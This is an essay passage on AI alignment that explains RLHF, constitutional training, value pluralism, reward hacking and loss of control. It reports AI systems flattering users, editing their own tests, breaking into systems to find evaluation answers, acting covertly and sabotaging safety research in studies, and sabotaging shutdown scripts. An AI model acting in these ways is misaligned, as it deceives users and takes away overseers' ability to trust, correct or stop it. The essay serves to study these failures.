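
He Jifeng named reinforcement learning from feedback as the technical route to alignment, and described two versions. The first, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns people's feedback into reward signals that steer the model towards high-quality output. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and ChatGPT used much the same method.

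The developers first collect comparisons. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and a paid rater ranks them. People are too slow to rate every answer during training, so the developers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. The Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

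P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B has a reward of 1, the predicted probability that the rater chooses A is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. The reward model's penalty is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the rater chose A, and about 1.31 if the rater chose B. In the second case, training raises B's reward relative to A's.

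The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. With nothing to hold it back, the language model could drift into odd text that happens to score well. The developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift:

adjusted reward = r − β log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_old is the probability the model assigned to the answer before this stage, p_new is the probability it assigns now, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer's probability has risen from 2% to 20%, the logarithm is about 2.3. With β = 0.2 the penalty is 0.46, which reduces a reward of 2 to 1.54.

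The choice of β has a large effect. Suppose the model can give only answers A and B, starts out equally likely to give either, and the rewards are again 2 and 1. The best balance between reward and drift makes each answer's probability proportional to p_old × e^(r/β). The model then gives A 73% of the time if β = 1 and more than 99% of the time if β = 0.2.

### Training on written principles

In He Jifeng's second version, people give the model explicit principles in advance, and the system automatically trains it to produce an initial ranking of its outputs. The closest match is *Constitutional AI*, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in December 2022, but this is an inference from his description, since he does not name a system in Xu Jinghui's report.

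Bai and colleagues trained a model in two stages. In the first, the model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a written principle and rewrote them, and was then fine-tuned on the rewrites. In the second, it produced pairs of answers, and a model judged which one better followed a principle. Those judgments replaced human ratings of harmlessness in training the reward model, while people still rated helpfulness. The rest of the procedure was ordinary reinforcement learning. The "initial ranking" He Jifeng mentioned corresponds to the second stage.

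Principles are easier to inspect than thousands of ratings, and a developer can change a principle without hiring raters again. But a model that misapplies a principle will probably repeat the same mistake across the whole training set.

Developers now use written principles more widely. The technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, describes using the model's own votes as feedback in this way. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its short list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour the company wants. Its models use the document to write training examples as well as to rank answers.

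### Whose interests and whose values?

After describing the two methods, He Jifeng said that "human training methods must also align with values". Training can go wrong when raters mark down a correct answer because a wrong one sounds better. The monk in *Journey to the West* makes the same mistake when a demon disguises itself as a harmless family. The Monkey King sees through the disguise and strikes the demon down, but the monk is fooled and punishes him with the spell.

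OpenAI made a related mistake with an update of GPT-4o in April 2025. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and the new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days and later wrote that the ratings had weakened the reward signal that was keeping flattery in check. The model had learned what the training rewarded, so the fault lay in the training method, as He Jifeng's remark would suggest.

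His definition works less well for a company that profits from collecting data. Suppose the company scores an assistant's answers by the user's rating, plus one point whenever the user agrees to share an address book. A frank answer rated 2 then scores lower than a pushy answer rated 1.5 that gets the user to agree, which scores 2.5. The resulting assistant serves its designers' interests and behaves as they expect. The harm to users is hardly unintended, so the clause about unintended harm doesn't exclude the assistant either. Only "human values" does, and in Xu Jinghui's report, He Jifeng doesn't say which part of the definition takes priority when they conflict. The assistant would fail more clearly under SHINE's wording.

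People also hold different values, though "human values" sounds like a single set. He Jifeng seems to have recognized this, since Xu Jinghui reports that he added that alignment tests technology and also puts culture under scrutiny. Ouyang and colleagues relied on about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. If 73% of raters prefer answer A, the reward model learns a reward difference of about 1, and with β = 0.2 the trained model can end up giving A more than 99% of the time. This is useful if the minority were careless, but if they held different values, training has almost erased their view.

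The philosopher Xu Yingjin (2025), in *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* ("The philosophical challenge the alignment problem poses to DeepSeek"), describes two ways of handling such conflicts and names them after Chinese dynasties. Xu likens DeepSeek to the decentralised Zhou because users can download the model and train it towards their own values, though they can also remove its safeguards. ChatGPT is likened to the centralised Qin because one developer controls the safeguards and tends to impose one simple set of values on everybody.

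Xu Yingjin also argues that values enter through the training text. Posing as an unmarried woman with a good income and her own home, he asked DeepSeek whether to marry soon, as her parents wished. It advised her to put herself first and keep her options open. He considers this a typically Western liberal answer, with no mention of a duty to raise children. One conversation is weak evidence of a general bias, but it illustrates a value that a model could have picked up without any developer choosing it.

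His further conclusion, that language models can never be properly aligned, is less convincing. He argues that training by reward and punishment shapes only outward behaviour, so the models, unlike people, cannot revise a preconception when they meet a counterexample. Part of his argument is that ChatGPT could handle only about 4,000 characters at a time, but current models can handle many times more. They can also drop an assumption when a prompt contradicts it, though not reliably.

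The dilemma doesn't depend on that argument. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's main AI standards committee, describes much the same problem. Outsiders can't easily audit a closed model's safeguards and users can't adjust them, while the developer of an open model can't fix every copy.

Xu Yingjin wants models to respect cultural variety but exclude extreme ideas, among which he counts separatism and subversion as well as terrorism. Someone has to define these terms. Alex Colville of the China Media Project (2025) describes a Chinese standard for generative AI that lists 31 safety risks, headed by violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. Colville asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. One did, and the other two described the government's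 efforts instead.

The two evasive answers may count as successful alignment under the standard. The same training can instil very different values, so evidence that it worked doesn't show that the values were good. *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm* (Sun and Wang, 2026) warns that pursuing a uniform set of values leads to "value hegemony". But some uniformity is hard to avoid, since few people would want local exceptions to a rule against helping with nerve agents.

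### Reward hacking

Even with agreed values, the developer has to turn them into a score, and a model can raise the score without doing what it was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. The drift penalty in RLHF limits this but doesn't remove the cause.

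Agents have more ways to cheat because they can interfere with their own evaluation. A coding agent, for example, can edit the tests its program is supposed to pass. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently looking for the material for their own evaluation. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), compares them to a candidate who leaves the exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong also notes that the researchers had relaxed the safety restrictions to measure the models' full ability, so the incident is weaker evidence of how models behave with their normal safeguards.

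Paul Christiano, who led early research on RLHF, thinks the problem could end in disaster. He argued in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that training favours goals that are easy to measure, and that the gap between those goals and what people want could do more damage as AI grows more powerful. Gao's experiments show the same gap on a small scale. In April 2023 Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, a figure based on his own judgment.

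### Evidence that the training works

Alignment training has nevertheless changed models a great deal. Raters in Ouyang's study preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They wanted a model that followed instructions, and training on human ratings improved this more than a hundredfold increase in size did. But the study measured what raters liked, and the GPT-4o update shows that people can like bad answers.

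*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides better evidence on control. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert action, such as secretly breaking a restriction or deliberately failing a test. This training, a descendant of He Jifeng's second method, reduced covert actions from 13% to 0.4% across more than 180 test environments, most of them unlike those used in training. But the model often recognised that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced covert behaviour, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

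Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a different weakness in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and pretend to behave well. Ordinary RLHF made it behave well in chats, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. Telling the model in its training prompts that cheating was acceptable in that setting helped more. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The result is odd, but it supports He Jifeng's view that the training method itself needs attention.

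Later training can also undo alignment by accident. In a 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and it then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Sun and Wang describe the result as an all-round "moral collapse". "All-round" overstates it, but 20% is high for training with no moral content.

### Loss of control

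Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. He Jifeng's phrase "unintended harmful consequences" is much milder. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine causes unintended harm, but its operator can still switch it off. He does not discuss loss of control in either report of his September 2023 speech, though he may have done so on other occasions. In October 2026 he called for explainable and verifiable systems, which is relevant to control but is not a warning about losing it.

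The Chinese word 失控 makes the two ideas easy to confuse. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the word for AI in Chinese writing and gave it two senses: a thing fails to operate according to set rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to steer and manage it. He Jifeng's phrase covers the first sense, while Christiano worries about the second.

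The argument for the second was available in Chinese when He Jifeng spoke. A month earlier, Xiong (2023), in *Large Language Model Alignment*, had based the need for alignment on two philosophical claims. The first is that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal. The second is that very different goals require some of the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, since a system that is switched off cannot achieve anything. Together, these claims explain how a model could resist people without malice, though neither proves that a given model will.

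Alignment in He Jifeng's sense might prevent this, but good values and human control are different properties. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) lists controllability and ethicality as separate aims. A perfectly obedient model would carry out a bad order, and a model with good values might resist correction because it judges the correction harmful.

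China's official guidance also treats human control as a requirement separate from value alignment. *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (TC260, 2024) named a future risk of AI seizing control from humans. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains how version 2.0, from September 2025, went further. An appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first and calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. For "extreme situations", the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control". China Daily reports that the appendix also asks for value alignment. The framework is not binding, though Sheehan and Singer expect parts of it to become technical standards.

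A circuit breaker resembles the monk's spell more closely than RLHF does, because a person uses it from outside and it doesn't rely on the model's values, but it works only if the model doesn't interfere with it. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Version 3.0 of the framework, from September 2026, mentions models that disabled shutdown scripts and lists insufficient alignment during training as a risk in itself.

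Sun and Wang would add built-in limits, including a function that gradually degrades a model until it stops working. This might work for a model on a company's own servers, but someone with a downloaded copy could remove the function.

Chinese experts disagree about how urgent the risk of losing control is. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that the risk exists but gives it medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely in the near term. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that in its own evaluations, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

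Formal methods could help with the circuit breaker, although He Jifeng does not propose this in any of the press reports. "After a halt order, the agent takes no further action" is an exact specification, and engineers could try to prove that the software around a model meets it. The proof would have to assume that the model cannot alter that software, but in Palisade's experiments models were able to alter it.
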